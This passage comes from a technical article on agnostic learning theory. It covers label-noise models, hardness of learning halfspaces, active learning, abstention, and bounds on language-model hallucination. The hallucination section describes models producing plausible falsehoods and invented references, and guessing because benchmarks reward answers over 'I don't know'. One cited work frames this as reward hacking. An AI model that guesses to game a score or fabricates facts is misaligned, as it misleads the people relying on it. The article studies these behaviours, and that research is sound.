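examples with δ held fixed. The Natarajan dimension, Nat, is the largest number of inputs that can each have two competing labels such that the class produces every combination of them. With only two labels it equals the VC dimension. The Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension, DS, counts inputs under a looser condition and is finite exactly when the class is learnable. It also governs the number of examples needed in the realizable case, so the part of the cost that is specific to imperfect classes depends on Nat alone.

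Their method first uses a realizable learner to reduce the possible labels for each input to a short list, and then learns to choose from the list. The list must include the best rule's answer in nearly all cases where that answer is correct. It isn't enough for the list to contain the correct label often. Suppose the label is 0 a third of the time and otherwise equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, and each rule in the class predicts one fixed label for every input. The best rule predicts 0 and is right a third of the time. A list of the numbers from 1 to 100 contains the correct label twice as often, but any prediction from it is right less than 1 percent of the time.

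The equivalence also holds for partial concept classes, whose rules may give no answer for some inputs. For example, a cutoff rule might be undefined within two points of the cutoff, to express the assumption that few patients score there. A missing answer counts as an error when measuring L\*. ERM may fail for these classes, but *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) constructs a learner that needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, as for ordinary classes. The best earlier bound multiplied d by ln²(d/ε), which is about 48 for d = 10 and ε = 0.01.

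*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies learning when an example may have several correct labels but the learner sees only one. For instance, a patient may have several acceptable treatments, but the records show only the one the doctor chose. The condition that determines learnability in the realizable case is no longer sufficient in the agnostic case, because a single demonstrated answer does not reveal which other answers are correct.

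### From linear programming to an NP-hard search

The construction of Hopkins and colleagues saves data but takes more computing time, because it must run the learner once for each way the class can label the inputs. A class of VC dimension d can label n inputs in up to (en/d)^d ways. For 1,000 inputs, cutoffs produce only 1,001 labellings, but for d = 10 the bound is about 2 × 10²⁴.

Halfspaces are the standard example of the computational problem. A halfspace multiplies each of N measurements by a weight, adds up the results and predicts disease if the total reaches a threshold. When some halfspace is error-free, linear programming needs only polynomial time to find one that fits the sample, because each labelled patient gives a linear inequality that the unknown weights and threshold must satisfy.

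If the best halfspace mislabels 10 of 1,000 patients, the inequalities have no common solution. Linear programming could still find the halfspace if someone first removed those 10 patients, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 patients from 1,000. No known method avoids this kind of search in general. Finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would also solve many other problems that researchers believe are intractable.

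*Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning* (2026) confirms that aiming only for an error within a constant factor of L\* restores the realizable rates. This weaker goal doesn't remove the computational difficulty, though. Early results had left open the possibility that it would, because they showed only that it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that gets at least 261/262 as many answers right as the best one. Later work lowered this fraction to 84/85.

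Two groups closed the remaining gap in 2006, and *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) strengthened the result. It considers conjunctions, such as "fever and cough and no rash", which are simple halfspaces. For any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that labels a fraction ½ + ε of the examples correctly, even when some conjunction labels a fraction 1 − ε correctly. With ε = 0.01, no polynomial-time algorithm can be relied on to find a halfspace that labels 51 percent of patients correctly, even when some conjunction labels 99 percent correctly, unless P = NP. Predicting the more common label for everyone already gets at least 50 percent right.

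The proof turns an NP-hard problem into a set of patients, so that a solution to the problem corresponds to a good rule. The positive and negative examples have matching averages and other low-order statistics. A halfspace that spreads its weight over many measurements produces almost the same totals for both groups, so it does little better than chance. A halfspace that relies on a few large weights can do better, but the positions of those weights then give an approximate solution to the problem.

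### What if the learner may return any rule?

These theorems cover only proper learners, which here must return a halfspace. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) shows that the problem remains NP-hard even when the learner may replace the weighted sum with a polynomial of any fixed degree. No one has proved NP-hardness for learners that may return any rule, and the evidence that this case is hard relies on stronger assumptions.

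*Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) bases its result on systems of parity equations. Each equation states whether an odd or even number of K chosen variables are true. If some assignment satisfies every equation, Gaussian elimination finds it quickly. If the best assignment violates even a small fraction of them, researchers know no fast way to distinguish the system from a random one, unless the number of equations is very large. Daniely converted these systems into training samples, so that an almost satisfiable system yields labels that some halfspace fits well and a random system yields random labels. A learner that reliably beat guessing on the first kind of sample could tell the two kinds of system apart. If telling them apart is hard, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error below ½ − 1/N^c for any c > 0, even when L\* is below an arbitrarily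 small constant.

Daniely's assumption concerns typical random puzzles, which might be easier than the hardest ones. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) reached a similar conclusion by assuming that certain problems about high-dimensional grids are hard in the worst case. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. In Tiegel's construction, positive and negative examples occupy alternating thin layers stacked in a secret direction. A polynomial that uses this direction separates the layers almost perfectly, and treating each product of measurements as a new measurement turns the polynomial into a halfspace. Without the secret direction, the inputs look like Gaussian noise with random labels.

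Very small values of L\* are an exception. If L\* is well below ε/N, a sample of about N/ε examples will probably contain none of the best halfspace's mistakes, and linear programming then succeeds. For a fixed ε, efficient methods work even when L\* is of order ln(N)/N, which is 0.7 percent for 1,000 measurements, ignoring constants.

Assumptions about the inputs also help. When the measurements follow a Gaussian distribution, a known algorithm achieves error within ε of the best halfspace's in time N^O(1/ε²). This is polynomial for any fixed ε, but at ε = 0.1 the exponent is about 100, and Tiegel's results imply that the exponent can't be much smaller. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends this kind of evidence to halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin.

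### Why a convex surrogate can miss the best halfspace

Training programs usually minimize a surrogate loss instead of the number of errors. For halfspaces the common surrogates are convex, so an algorithm can minimize them efficiently, but the result may not be a good classifier. With labels of +1 and −1 and a linear score s, the hinge loss of an example is max(0, 1 − ys). It is zero when the score is confidently correct (ys ≥ 1) and grows linearly as ys falls below 1.

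Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, give an example with four groups on a line. Suppose 45 percent of cases are positive and lie at +0.05, and 45 percent are negative and lie at −0.05. Another 5 percent are negative at +1, and the last 5 percent are positive at −1. Predicting "positive" to the right of zero is wrong only about the two distant groups, so its error is 10 percent. With the linear score s = x, its average hinge loss is

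0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.055.

The reversed score s = −x is wrong about the two large groups, but its average loss is only

0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.945,

which is the lowest that any linear function can reach. Minimizing the hinge loss therefore leads to a 90 percent error. The large groups lie so close to the boundary that getting them wrong costs little more than getting them right, while each distant mistake is expensive. Ben-David, Loker and their co-authors prove that for any convex loss and any L\* above zero, similar examples bring the error as close to 100 percent as one likes.

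A margin limits the error that can result from minimizing a convex loss. If inputs are scaled to have length at most 1, and ν is the fraction of cases that the best halfspace either mislabels or leaves within 1/B of its boundary, then the minimizer of the hinge loss has an error below (B + 1)ν. For B = 9 and ν = 2 percent, this bound is 20 percent, and no convex loss can guarantee less than half of that. The guarantee worsens with the square of B for the squared hinge loss and exponentially with B for the exponential loss. Earlier theory that justified convex surrogates assumed a class rich enough to contain the best predictor of any kind, which is close to the weaker sense of realizability.

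Having well-behaved inputs makes the problem less severe but doesn't remove it. In *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022) constructed a well-behaved distribution on which minimizing the logistic loss, another common surrogate, leaves an error of order √L\*, which is on the order of 10 percent if L\* is 1 percent. A second optimization, using the hinge loss, reduces the error to order L\*, up to logarithmic factors.

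### Label errors in order of harm

The hardness theorems for agnostic learning allow label errors to follow any pattern. Learning can be much easier if the errors are assumed to be less harmful. The table orders the main models of label error by how much they harm learning, with d and δ fixed and logarithmic factors ignored. The last column covers halfspaces, with no assumption about the distribution of inputs.

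| Model | How errors arise | Examples needed | What efficient algorithms reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Every label flips with the same probability η < ½ | 1/ε | Any accuracy |
| Massart (bounded) noise | The flip probability varies by case, up to η < ½ | 1/ε | Error of about η |
| Tsybakov noise | The flip probability may approach ½, but only rarely | Between 1/ε and 1/ε² | No better than for Massart noise |
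| Adversarial labels | Any labels may be wrong | 1/ε² | Little better than guessing, unless L\* is tiny |
| Malicious errors | An opponent replaces a fraction η of the examples, inputs included | No number is enough for errors much below η | Good accuracy if η is tiny |

Random flips barely slow learning down unless η is close to one half. Suppose the true rule f belongs to a finite class, and compare it with a rule g that is wrong about more than a fraction ε of patients. On the sample, g can match f only if at least half of the labels on which they disagree are wrong. For k such labels, a standard Chernoff bound puts the probability of this at no more than (2√(η(1 − η)))^k. Repeating the elimination argument of the previous section with this factor gives

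n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (ε(1 − 2√(η(1 − η)))).

For 1,000 rules, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 991 examples without noise, about 2,480 at η = 0.1 and about 49,000 at η = 0.4. It also covers Massart noise, because labels that flip less often only make learning easier. Here ε measures mistakes about patients, not disagreement with the records. The factor 1/ε² from the previous section returns when some labels are almost as likely to be wrong as right.

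Massart noise makes learning computationally much harder than random flips do, even though it may corrupt fewer labels. Suppose doctors mislabel 10 percent of the patients in an unusual group that makes up a tenth of all patients, and label everyone else correctly. The true halfspace then disagrees with 1 percent of the records. If the doctors mislabelled 10 percent of patients in every group, an efficient algorithm could recover the halfspace to any accuracy. A learner could even out the noise by flipping extra labels where mistakes are rare, but it doesn't know where that is.

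*Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019) gave the first efficient algorithm for this model, with an error of at most η + ε, or slightly more than 10 percent in the example. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, showed that this error bound is nearly the best possible. If certain noisy linear equations are hard to distinguish from random numbers, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error below a constant fraction of η, even when L\* is far smaller. This limit does not apply to some special input distributions. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) describes a series of polynomial-time algorithms for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere.

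Tsybakov noise removes the fixed ceiling on the flip probability η(x) and limits how often it comes close to one half. For constants A and α, with 0 < α < 1, the condition is

P(η(x) ≥ ½ − t) ≤ A t^(α/(1−α)) for every t between 0 and ½.

With A = 1 and α = ½, at most 10 percent of cases may have a flip probability of 40 percent or more, and at most 1 percent may reach 49 percent. The number of examples needed for an excess error of ε grows as 1/ε^(2−α), so learning takes more examples as α falls. Statisticians had largely settled how many examples are needed when *Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2020) took up the computational side of the problem, which was still largely unresolved. Later that year, *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2020) gave an efficient method for a broad family of input distributions. Without an assumption about the input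 distribution, the hardness results for Massart noise apply, since Massart noise is a special case of Tsybakov noise.

In the adversarial model, the labels may be wrong in any pattern, and L\* is the only measure of how wrong they are. *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* (2005) contrasted this model with random label flips, for which a range of effective algorithms existed. Under adversarial errors, even unlimited data and computing power don't guarantee that the learned rule is right about the patients. If an opponent changes 5 percent of the labels, a rule can fit the records as well as the true rule does and still be wrong about 10 percent of patients: the 5 percent whose labels were changed and another 5 percent whose labels were not.

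A malicious opponent can also invent patients. Suppose 10 percent of the examples are fake, and a ninth of all real patients share some pattern of symptoms. Genuine records of this pattern make up 0.9 × 1/9 = 10 percent of the sample. If every fake record shows the same pattern with the opposite label, both labels appear equally often, and the learner cannot tell which is correct, however much data it has. In general, malicious errors at rate η can make an error of η/(1 − η) unavoidable. If a realizable learner needs m examples and η is as small as 1/m, about 37 percent of samples of size m contain no fakes, so the learner can run on several samples and keep the rule that does best on further data.

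With "nasty" noise, the opponent inspects the whole sample before choosing which examples to replace. This noise is at least as hard to handle as malicious noise at the same rate. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes a lack of general results comparing the two for efficient learners.

### Which kind do human mistakes resemble?

Diakonikolas and colleagues mention human annotation as a case where error rates vary between inputs. This is a passing remark, not a measurement, but it is plausible. A clerk who mistypes labels might flip them at random, whereas a radiologist is more likely to misread a faint shadow than an obvious fracture. Her errors are Massart noise if she is still right clearly more than half the time on every kind of image, but Tsybakov noise is a better description if she is close to guessing on a few.

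Neither model covers a mistaken belief. The doctor in the first section labels everyone between 60 and 70 as healthy and is wrong every time, so the flip probability in that range is 100 percent. Only the adversarial model allows for this, although the doctor does not intend to mislead anyone. Asking the same doctor again would not expose the mistake, and asking colleagues with the same training might not either.

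Human errors that fall under the adversarial model may be easier to learn from than its worst cases. The hard samples in the proofs of Daniely and Tiegel hide a puzzle or a secret direction that no fast algorithm is known to find, and a doctor's misconceptions are unlikely to have that structure. The theorems rule out an efficient algorithm that is guaranteed to work for every pattern of mistakes, but they leave open whether one could learn from a particular clinic's records.

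## Can a learner still choose its questions and know when to abstain?

The learners so far received labels for a random sample and had to classify every new case. An active learner chooses which cases to have labelled, and a selective classifier may decline to answer. If some rule in the class is error-free, an active learner can sometimes need exponentially fewer labels, and a selective classifier can guarantee that every answer it gives is right. If every rule errs, the saving in labels shrinks to a factor of about 1/L\*, and the selective classifier can guarantee only that its answers match the best rule's, even where that rule is wrong.

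### Binary search and a single wrong answer

Suppose that, in the clinic where everyone who scores at least 60 is ill, an active learner can ask a specialist to diagnose a patient with any score it chooses. It starts at 50, where a healthy patient rules out every cutoff up to 50. An ill patient at 75 then rules out every cutoff above 75. Each answer halves the remaining range. After seven answers the range is 100/128, or about 0.8 points, so any cutoff in it has an error below 1 percent. A passive learner, which gets random examples, needs about 369 labels to reach the same accuracy with 95 percent confidence, because it has to wait for patients who score within a point of the cutoff on each side. To reach an error of 0.1 percent, the active learner needs three more answers, while the passive learner needs ten times as many labels.

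Patients with a chosen score may not be available, but a pool of unlabelled records works almost as well. A cutoff can label 369 patients in only 370 ways, so the learner needs only nine diagnoses to work out the rest.

If each answer is wrong with probability 0.1, all seven are right with probability 0.9⁷, or 48 percent. A wrong answer discards the half that contains the true cutoff, and later answers cannot bring it back. If the specialist mistakenly calls the patient at 50 ill, the search continues below 50. Six correct answers then move it up to just under 50, and the resulting rule misclassifies about a tenth of all patients.

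When the mistakes are independent, the learner can ask each question several times and take the majority answer. Five answers per question (35 in total) raise the chance of a faultless search to 94 percent, and seven (49 in total) raise it to 98 percent. But Zhang and Chaudhuri (2014) note in *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* that binary search is generally inconsistent in the agnostic setting, so its error need not approach L\* however many labels it uses.

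Repeating the questions does not help, for example, when the answers are correct but the class is too simple. Suppose the disease affects everyone who scores 80 or more and also everyone between 45 and 55. The best cutoff is 80, with an error of 10 percent. Binary search finds an ill patient at 50, discards every higher cutoff and settles near 45, where its error is 25 percent. Asking the specialist again would produce the same result because the answers were already correct.

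### From CAL to A²

The CAL algorithm, named after its inventors Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, is more cautious than binary search. *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (Huang, Salgia and Zhao, 2019) describes CAL as keeping the version space and requesting a label only when two rules in it disagree about the new case. The region of disagreement is the set of all such cases. With the five patients from the first section (healthy at 35, 48 and 57, ill at 66 and 81), this region lies between 57 and 66. CAL doesn't request a diagnosis for a patient at 30, because all remaining cutoffs give the same label.

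In a stream of patients, CAL needs the i-th patient's label only if no earlier patient scored between that patient and the true cutoff, which happens with probability at most 2/i. Over 369 patients, these probabilities add up to at most about 12, so CAL learns as much from about 12 labels, on average, as a passive learner does from 369.

How much CAL saves depends on how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks. Hanneke introduced a measure of this in 2007, the disagreement coefficient θ, which *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) defines formally. It is based on the rules that disagree with the best rule h\* on at most a fraction r of cases. The probability that at least two of these rules disagree on a new case is divided by r, and θ is the largest value of this ratio for any r above the target error ε, or 1 if that is larger.

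The cutoff rules within 5 percent of h₆₀ are those with cutoffs from 55 to 65, which disagree on 10 percent of patients, so θ = 2. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) gives a value of order √N for halfspaces through the origin when the N measurements are spread uniformly over a sphere. The coefficient cannot exceed 1/ε. Interval rules reach this maximum if nobody at the clinic is ill. Every interval one point wide is then within 1 percent of the correct rule, but together these intervals cover all the scores, so θ = 100 at ε = 0.01. Learning that a patient at one score is healthy reveals almost nothing about the other scores. *Activized Learning* (2011) reports that for many problems, active learning is no better than passive learning in the worst case.

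The coefficient leads to an estimate of the number of labels. Once all surviving rules have an error of at most r, the region of disagreement has a probability of at most θr. To halve r, a learner needs about d/r more random cases, where d is the VC dimension. Only a fraction θr of these require labels, which makes about dθ labels. Reaching ε takes log₂(1/ε) halvings, so the total is of order

dθ log(1/ε).

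*Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (2024) gives the same expression for the realizable case, up to smaller logarithmic factors.

As with binary search, one mistaken label can make CAL remove the best rule from the version space. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford replaced CAL with A² ("agnostic active"). A² computes a confidence interval for each rule's error and discards a rule only when its whole interval lies above another rule's.

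Suppose there are 101 cutoffs, from 0 to 100, and a clerk flips 10 percent of the labels at random. After 1,000 random labels, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give 95 percent confidence that every cutoff's observed error rate is within 6.4 points of its true rate. If the best observed rate is 10 percent, A² can discard any cutoff with an observed error rate above 23 percent. A cutoff's error rises by 0.8 points for each point it is away from 60, so roughly the cutoffs from 44 to 76 remain.

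The next labels come only from the 32 percent of patients who score in that range. A cutoff that is one percentage point worse overall is about three points worse among these patients, so the learner can detect the difference with about a tenth as many labels. L\* is unknown, so the learner can't calculate in advance how many labels it needs. Zhang and Chaudhuri instead have the learner double the number of labels until the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

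### Why the saving is limited

Under realizability, the region of disagreement shrinks to almost nothing, but in the agnostic case it may stop shrinking before then. Two rules can each have error close to L\* and still disagree on nearly 2L\* of all cases, because they err on different cases. The region's probability φ can therefore stay at about 2θL\*.

Within the region, an overall excess error of ε becomes ε/φ, and the best rule's error may be as high as L\*/φ. Substituting these values into the passive formula dL\*/ε² gives

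d(L\*/φ)/(ε/φ)² = dL\*φ/ε²,

which is of order θdL\*²/ε² when φ is about 2θL\*. One factor L\* comes from the noise in the labels and the other from the size of the region that remains in dispute.

The coin argument from the second section shows why no choice of questions can remove the term dL\*²/ε² in general. Suppose a fraction 2L\* of patients share one ambiguous score, at which the chance of disease is either ½ − γ or ½ + γ, and all other patients are easy to diagnose. The best rule errs on slightly fewer than L\* of all patients, and choosing the wrong label for the ambiguous group adds 4γL\* to its error. To keep the excess error below ε, the learner has to detect a bias of γ = ε/(4L\*). This takes on the order of 1/γ² = 16L\*²/ε² labels, even if every question concerns the ambiguous group. A passive learner sees such a patient only once in every 1/(2L\*) cases, so it needs on the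 order of L\*/ε² labels. Splitting the group among d separate scores multiplies both label counts by d.

With L\* = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a passive learner needs on the order of 1,000d labels and an active learner needs at least on the order of 100d. The table sets d = 10 and extends the comparison from the second section. It uses d(L\*/ε² + 1/ε) for passive learning and d(L\*²/ε² + ln(1/ε)) for active learning, dropping θ and all other constants.

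| L\* | Passive, ε = 0.01 | Active, ε = 0.01 | Passive, ε = 0.005 | Active, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 46 | 2,000 | 53 |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 56 | 6,000 | 93 |
| 0.1 | 11,000 | 1,046 | 42,000 | 4,053 |
| 0.3 | 31,000 | 9,046 | 122,000 | 36,053 |

With an error-free rule, the active learner needs seven more labels to halve ε. At L\* = 0.1, halving ε almost quadruples the number of labels it needs, as it does for the passive learner. Active learning keeps a large advantage as long as L\* is no greater than ε, so it can be worthwhile even when realizability doesn't hold exactly.

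A² can also use far more labels than necessary. *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* (2021) shows that this is true of any method that samples uniformly from the region of disagreement, because some cases there provide much more information than others. In *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, Price and Zhou (2023) compare their algorithm with the best possible one for a given class and input distribution. If the best algorithm can reach an error of order L\* with m labels, theirs does so with on the order of m log|H| labels. For a class of 1,000 rules, log|H| is about 7, and improving on this factor in general is NP-hard.

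A clinic that diagnoses patients as they arrive must either request a label for each patient or predict it. Huang and colleagues study this setting, assuming Tsybakov noise and a class that contains the Bayes-optimal rule. Over a stream of any length, their algorithm makes on average less than half a mistake more than the best rule. If the noise parameter α is ½, the number of labels it requests grows as T^(2/3) for T patients, ignoring logarithms, so a stream eight times as long needs about four times as many labels. Under Massart noise, the number grows only logarithmically.

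### Answering only when every candidate agrees

A trained learner can also use disagreement to decide when to abstain. In 2010 El-Yaniv and Wiener studied a simple rule under which the classifier answers only if all hypotheses in the version space give the same label. If some hypothesis in the class is error-free, it belongs to the version space, so any unanimous label is also its label, and the classifier makes no mistakes on the cases it answers. This guarantee holds for every training sample, without the usual failure probability δ.

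Abstaining lowers coverage, the share of cases that the classifier answers. In the earlier example, the cutoff rules that fit all five patients disagree only on scores between 57 and 66, so coverage is 91 percent if scores are spread evenly. Interval rules also disagree on scores above 81, which reduces coverage to 72 percent. If the class contains every possible rule, the rules that fit agree only on scores the learner has already seen. A richer class is more likely to contain an error-free rule, but it also makes the classifier abstain more often.

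Zhang and Chaudhuri let the classifier answer more cases by permitting a small error η. Their method uses linear programming to answer as many cases as possible while disagreeing with each surviving rule on at most a fraction η of all cases. With η = 1 percent, the classifier in the example can call patients between 57 and 58 healthy and those between 65 and 66 ill. It then abstains on 7 percent of patients instead of 9.

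The original guarantee depends entirely on realizability. Suppose the true cutoff is 70 and the record of the patient at 66 is wrong. Every cutoff above 57 and up to 66 still fits the sample, and all of these cutoffs classify a healthy patient at 68 as ill. The version space isn't empty, so the learner has no sign that anything is wrong.

For the agnostic setting, El-Yaniv and Wiener replaced the version space with the set of rules whose observed error is close to the lowest. With high probability this set contains h\*, so when all its rules agree, their answer is the one h\* would give. Zhang and Chaudhuri proved that their predictor gives a wrong answer on at most a fraction η of all cases in the realizable setting, and at most L\* + η in the agnostic setting.

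For example, suppose the cutoffs from 55 to 65 remain after training in the clinic where a harmless condition produces all scores above 90. These cutoffs disagree only about patients who score between 55 and 65, so the classifier abstains on those patients, although the best cutoff, h₆₀, classifies them all correctly. They all classify patients above 90 as ill, so the classifier does too, and it is wrong about every one of them. It answers 90 percent of cases and misclassifies 10 percent of all patients, so its error rate on the cases it answers is 11 percent. This is worse than the 10 percent error rate of h₆₀, which never abstains.

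Disagreement among the candidates measures doubt about which rule is best, not the chance that the best rule is wrong about a particular patient. Chow's 1970 rejection rule uses that chance, abstaining when it exceeds a fixed threshold. At the clinic with overlapping scores, the best rule has a 10 percent chance of being wrong about a patient who scores 60 or above and a 5 percent chance below 60. If abstaining is 7 percent as bad as a mistake, the threshold is 7 percent, and the classifier should answer only for patients below 60. But to apply Chow's rule, the learner has to estimate p(x), the probability of disease at each score.

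### A lower bound on false statements

Language models also have to choose between answering and abstaining. A base model, which is pretrained on a large body of text, sometimes produces plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025; peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use the error of a yes-or-no classifier to derive a lower bound on how often this happens.

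Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. The model assigns a probability to each statement, and its rate of false statements, err, is the total probability it gives to E. Anyone can turn the model into a classifier by accepting a statement as valid when its probability exceeds 1/|E|. Let c be the error of this classifier on a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution, which contains no falsehoods, and half are drawn uniformly from E. The theorem states that

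err ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration and is no longer a failure probability. It is the difference between the total probability of the accepted statements under the model and under the training distribution.

Suppose the statements give the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally likely to come up. For each person, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so |V|/|E| is about 0.3 percent. The model has learned 800 birthdays and spreads the remaining 20 percent of its probability evenly over all 365 dates for the other 200 people. Each of those statements falls just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all, including the 200 true ones. Those 200 are a fifth of the valid statements, which make up half the test, so c = 10 percent. With δ = 0, the bound is 19.7 percent, and the model actually makes false statements 19.9 percent of the time.

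The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. Each false statement the classifier accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to c, but the model assigns that statement a probability of more than 1/|E|, which accounts for the factor of two. The model assigns little probability to any valid statement the classifier rejects. If the model is calibrated, it assigns the rejected statements as a whole the same probability as the training distribution does, so any probability the valid ones lack relative to that distribution goes to false ones.

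The link with realizability comes from considering every classifier obtainable from a family of models by changing the weights and the threshold. If L\* is the lowest error among them, c cannot be smaller than L\*. For models that respond to prompts, Kalai and colleagues obtain

err ≥ 2L\* − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ,

where V_c and E_c contain the valid and false responses to a prompt c. A calibrated model from a family with a large L\* must therefore often produce false statements, however much data it receives.

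One example is the trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so L\* = ½. By a version of the theorem for multiple-choice questions, its error is then at least 50 percent. More recent models make comparable mistakes when they count letters, because they process text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in steps, spelled the word out and found one.

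Birthdays illustrate estimation error instead, because a family of models may be able to store every date even if the training data omits some. If facts follow no pattern, the share of the training data made up of facts that appear exactly once estimates how often a new prompt will concern an unseen fact. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20 percent of birthdays. The exact theorem subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N and some smaller terms, where N is the number of training examples. For a calibrated model, it guarantees only that the hallucination rate is at least about 8 percent at a million examples and 18 percent at 100 million.

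### Is hallucination inevitable?

The bound assumes a calibrated model, error-free training data, and far more false responses than valid ones. Pretraining favours calibration because if δ were not zero, rescaling the probabilities of the accepted statements would reduce the training loss. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the training data to make the problem worse. An earlier theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) did not cover prompts or abstention. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this earlier bound becomes vacuous for a large enough corpus unless one also assumes a certain regularity in the probabilities.

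A model can avoid false statements by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never hallucinates, though it is a poor model of ordinary text. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) summarizes a result by Xu and colleagues that language models cannot learn all computable functions, so they cannot avoid every hallucination when used as general problem solvers. The database system is compatible with this result because it leaves most questions unanswered.

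Kalai and colleagues attribute the hallucinations that remain after further training partly to how developers score models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025 mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores more on average than abstaining. They suggest stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and, as in Chow's rule, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

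*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that hallucination comes from the nature of generative models, and that explaining it by incentives assumes that a model can represent facts and detect when they are missing. The lower bound can accommodate such a limitation, which would appear as a large L\*. The objection matters more for the proposed remedy, because abstention reduces errors only if a model's uncertainty is related to its mistakes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and incentives as causes but do not separate them empirically.

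Invented references are hard for the theory to explain. Publications tend to be mentioned many times, so few should be one-off facts, yet models have often made references up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. That would be approximation error, but this explanation is hard to test because L\* is hard to calculate for a large network.

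The same paper provides some evidence that abstention helps. A model gave two independent answers to each of 4,326 factual questions, then judged whether they were consistent and abstained if they weren't. For GPT-5, correct answers fell from 49 to 42 percent, while the reported scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14 percent. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would rank this safer version lower. Announcing the penalties was not enough to make the models cautious. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models tested scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering.

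Like El-Yaniv and Wiener's rule, the check treats agreement as a reason to answer. GPT-5 was still wrong on about a quarter of the questions it answered, because two answers from the same model can agree and both be wrong, just as the surviving cutoffs all misdiagnose the healthy patient at 95.

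## What happens to a learner that updates beliefs when all its hypotheses are false?

A learner can consider many hypotheses and adjust its confidence in each as evidence arrives. When all of them are false, the result depends on how it makes those adjustments. Weighted voting performs close to the best hypothesis in the class, but Bayesian updating can assign almost all the confidence to a hypothesis that makes more mistakes than another in the class.

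### Elimination and weighted voting

In online learning, cases arrive one at a time and the learner predicts each label before seeing it. Blum (2025) motivates this setting in *Online learning* by asking what a learner can achieve without assuming that the data come from a fixed distribution. The usual measure of success is the number of mistakes.

The halving algorithm keeps the version space and predicts the label that most of the remaining rules give. Whenever it makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, and it discards them. If one rule in H is perfect, that rule is never discarded, so the algorithm makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, however long the sequence. For 1,000 rules the limit is 9, because a tenth halving would leave less than one rule.

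Without a perfect rule, the algorithm can discard every rule it has. If each of the 1,000 rules errs on at least 1 percent of independent cases, the elimination argument from the second section shows that the chance of any rule surviving 991 rounds is below 5 percent. Once all the rules are gone, the learner has no basis for a prediction.

Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, replaced elimination with a penalty. Every rule starts with a weight of 1, the learner predicts the label with more total weight behind it, and a wrong rule loses part of its weight. Suppose it loses half. When the learner errs, at least half of the total weight was on wrong rules, so the total falls to at most three quarters of its previous value. A rule with m mistakes still has a weight of (1/2)^m, and the total can't be smaller than that. After M mistakes by the learner, therefore,

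(1/2)^m ≤ |H|(3/4)^M.

Solving for M gives the bound in *Learning from experts*, M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂|H|). If the best of 1,000 rules makes 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, the learner makes at most about 2,430.

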